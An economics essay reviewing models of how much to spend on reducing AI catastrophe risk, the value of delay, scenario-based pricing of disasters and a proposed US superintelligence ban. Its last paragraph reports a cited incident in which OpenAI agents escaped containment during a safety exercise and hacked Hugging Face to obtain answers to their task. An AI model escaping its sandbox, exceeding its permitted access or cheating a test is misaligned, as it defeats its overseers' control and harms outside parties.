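Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and works out how much to spend on making it safer. If AI exposes each American to a 1% risk of death, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is 1% of the usual $10 million value of a statistical life. That is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000. But the money protects all the years a person has left, and the cost could be spread over 20 years, at $5,000 a year or about 6% of GDP.

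That would be the right amount only for a remedy certain to work. In Jones's model, people choose how much to spend, x, over a period of several years. At the end of it they face a single risk of extinction, δ(x), which is lower if they have spent more. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Here u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption, δ′(x) is the change in risk per extra dollar, V is the utility of the rest of life and β discounts it because it lies in the future. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, the condition becomes

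s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the size of the risk, and the third is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180 for an average American. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the product of the three is 1.8%.

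Jones has to assume how spending affects the risk to get the full results. In the baseline case, γ is 2 and the risk is 1%, arriving after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
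| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs, including initial risks from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These simulations, like every row of the table except the last, give no weight to future generations.

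The spending percentages in this March 2025 draft are too high given the value of life it uses. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life ten years from now is worth about 120 years' income, as the draft assumes, that reduction is worth only 0.4 years' income, a quarter of its cost.

The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. The draft measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values life in single years' income, so it gives lives ten times too much weight. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The figures of 8.3% and 15.8% are then correct for risks of 5% and 10%, not 0.5% and 1%. The simulations have the same problem, so the share of runs with no spending should be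 much larger than a third.

This weakens the claim that even a small risk justifies enormous spending, but the case for spending remains strong for anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% and expects the danger within about a decade. Counting future generations also matters more than it first appeared. With one future generation included, the corrected formula gives about 5% of GDP even for a 1% risk.

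Jones begins with a comparison to Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans. They cut back their economic activity in response, giving up nearly 4% of GDP. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. People could also see the disease spreading, and they knew that keeping apart would protect them. The episode is good evidence that a rich country will make a large sacrifice when it is frightened, but it is weak evidence of how much to spend each year on an untested remedy for a danger that may not exist.

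### How much safety does money buy?

Shulman and Thornley make a parallel argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for pandemics) to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

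Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion, which they expect to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, this would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if benefits to future generations and foreigners are ignored.

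They prefer this argument to the longtermist one partly because the longtermist one implies too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, and voters would remove any government that tried.

The weak point in this argument is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible worlds consistent with present evidence and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate more clearly but adds no evidence for it. Most of the budget would also go on pandemics, where spending is easier to justify because the measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks no worse than Covid-19. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion.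 By the same valuation, that part would need to lower the risk by about one in 65,000 to break even.

The published assumptions differ widely when each is converted into the cost of removing one percentage point of risk. The conversions are approximate, and the second covers three kinds of catastrophe.

| Assumption | Cost of removing one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, for the first dollars spent | about $80 trillion |
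| Shulman and Thornley's programme | $4 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety | $1 trillion |

At $10 million a life, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about $33 trillion to 330 million Americans. Spending is a poor use of money under the first assumption and an excellent one under the other two, so people who agree about the size of the risk and the value of a life can disagree completely about the budget. None of these figures has been measured, and the cost of reducing the risk further probably rises as the best projects run out. Both are reasons to start with a modest programme and find out what it achieves.

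### The value of waiting

Delay can also provide information. Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being worth 100 points and a 10% chance of doing irreversible harm worth −500. Deploying it at once is worth 40 points on average. Now suppose a year's delay would use up 3% of the gains but, if the technology is harmful, would give some chance of discovering this and cancelling the project. The delay would lose 2.7 points on average, and discovery would save 50 if it were certain, so the delay is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above about 5%. If the delay used up 30% of the gains instead, the chance would have to be above 54%.

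Nobody in this example dislikes risk. Waiting is valuable because people can change course before the harm but not after it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a whole economy using this idea. A new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread through every sector, but it might turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

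Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. For as long as nothing goes wrong, people grow more confident:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and half of the sectors can't switch back after a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to 3%. At the start, the yearly chance that a disaster happens and a particular sector can't switch back is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%. The sector should adopt the technology only when the extra output from a year's use exceeds 0.5% of the lasting loss that such a disaster would cause. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and the others follow increasingly quickly as confidence grows.

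In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Adoption is slower partly because they assume that the harm from a disaster is proportional to what the technology can do, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay at the beginning loses less of it. If the damage is instead smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

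Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each sector according to the harm it might do to others there. If a government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date.

The 40- and 60-year figures are unsuitable as estimates for superintelligence. In the model, people learn simply as time passes, at the same speed whether the technology is in use everywhere or nowhere. This is reasonable for misuse that researchers can spot in small trials, but people would learn little about whether they could control a superintelligence from 20 years without one. The damage in the example is also only one to five times a sector's output, which the rest of the economy can survive, whereas extinction would leave no sectors to switch back.

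In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning by doing as well as by waiting. A company learns about its technology by expanding it, but can't undo the expansion. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can deal with this by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. Society then does at least as well, on average, as if the regulator had chosen the pace directly, whatever the company knows and however much it gains.

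The reasoning is that a company with such incentives will normally want to go as fast as the cap allows. If it goes more slowly, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn more by waiting, and its caution benefits everyone. A speed limit also gives protective measures time to catch up, which Koh and Sanguanmoo treat as a separate reason to go slowly.

The guarantee is only as good as the regulator's judgement, because the cap follows the path the regulator would have chosen. A regulator who badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high. The model also includes only one company, and a national cap does not slow a competitor abroad.

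Delay has other downsides. People may die before a cure arrives, as in Bostrom's models, and any other dangers that AI would reduce continue in the meantime. A pause is therefore easier to justify when there is a specific experiment to run or safeguard to finish than when people are only hoping for an unspecified solution.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

To weigh such costs, regulators need an estimate of the damage, and for AI they can't get one from past disasters. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those that "God alone knows". Their scenario writers move dangers from the last group into the second, so that underwriters can price them.

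Each scenario is a story with named places, a sequence of events and the people or machines responsible at each step. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, then spreads it in the New York subway during a winter rush hour. The underwriters don't help write the scenarios. An agency adds their estimates to those for past disasters, publishes the result and commissions the next scenario. It stops when another round would cost more than the information is worth.

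Each story adds its yearly probability times its expected loss. Suppose that one describes a power failure with a 1-in-100 chance and a cost of $200 billion, and another a pandemic with a 1-in-5,000 chance and a cost of $10 trillion. Each adds $2 billion a year, for a total of $4 billion. An analyst who would have thought of only a quarter of this danger unaided will underestimate the total by $3 billion. In general, the shortfall is

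(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where π is the share of the danger that the analyst would have noticed anyway, λ is the yearly frequency and ξ the average loss.

This result nearly follows from the assumptions, because adding dangers to a list can only raise the total, and in the model the underwriters' errors in estimating losses cancel out on average. The reason for keeping the writers and underwriters apart is that people who have just invented a vivid disaster may struggle to believe it is improbable, while an underwriter can read the same story and put its frequency near zero. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the separation fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, since a single inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to ban a harmless system.

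The stories may be worth having even if the prices are poor. A good story includes a step at which somebody could have prevented the disaster, so a government can use it to decide where to put safeguards. But publishing the stories carries a danger, because terrorists can read them too. An AI with hostile goals could also choose a plan that nobody had written about.

The method also assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out the shallow fat tail. It assumes that disasters occur independently, but a newly discovered software weakness would more likely set off several attacks in a row. Most importantly, there are no real events to check the underwriters' estimates against.

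Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose an AI version of an exercise the US government runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest terrorism insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Estimated losses exceeded $240 billion in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

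At that price, an AI version looks worth trying. It would work best for disasters that resemble things insurers already cover, such as a failed power grid or a week without cloud computing. But in the terrorism exercise insurers mainly estimate losses, and for AI it is harder to estimate how likely the disaster is. The proposal's supporters expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, but it can do that only if underwriters also have to give probabilities.

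Financial markets could in principle supply estimates of the probability of an AI disaster. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in AI Frontiers, explains that insurers pass on the risk of hurricanes and other disasters by selling catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. If investors will hold such a bond for three percentage points more interest than a safe one pays, they presumably think the yearly chance of disaster is below about 3%. For now, insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses and often doubt they could cover them, according to the policy site EconoFact.

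Insurance and bond prices cannot reflect the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on a policy or care about an investment loss. A bond's price would therefore be the same whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten. These methods can improve estimates of disasters that people would survive, and they may be the best available for those.

### Setting a limit

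A government or company could also set a maximum risk it will tolerate. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks have mostly set limits on capabilities instead. For example, if a model can give expert help with a biological weapon to a novice, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of the view that going slowly allows time for such protections.

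A capability limit is easier to test than a probability, but it doesn't specify how much risk is tolerated. Suppose a company will release a dangerous model only if its safeguards block 99% of attempts at misuse. If 100 people a year try, one gets through, and if 10,000 try, 100 do. The same rule permits a hundred times as much danger in the second case, and the total risk also depends on how many of those who get through would succeed in making a weapon.

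American guidance on ordinary hazards instead puts a price on risk, as Shulman and Thornley's calculation does, and sets no maximum. At the 7% discount rate that agencies have used as their upper figure, a death ten years away counts for about half as much as a death today. A regulator could apply this method to extinction, but the answer would again depend on how effectively the spending or delay reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

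The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill has not become law, and Axios called its support unclear (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

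The pause fits the argument for waiting to learn, since it ends when the regulator is ready. The regulator would then have to decide how much risk is tolerable, whether or not its rules included a number. The permanent ban makes no allowance for learning. Under the growth models, it is the right policy only if the risk will stay above the cut-off however much research people do. With a γ of 2, that cut-off was 4.9% for permanently faster growth and 29% if AI also halved mortality. A later Congress could repeal the ban if the evidence improved, although that might be politically difficult.

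How much the ban would cost depends on what it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out a takeover that disempowers humanity. The first part includes systems no better than a capable person, which most definitions of superintelligence leave out. A ban that wide would give up more of the ordinary gains from AI, for which economists have the best evidence. The second part is closer to the danger the bill's sponsors fear, but a regulator would need a safe way to test whether a system could disempower humanity.

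Such tests can go wrong. In their announcement, Sanders and Casar cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Supporters of a ban can take this as a reason to stop now. It is also an example of learning by doing, since people found a serious fault while the damage was still small enough to repair.
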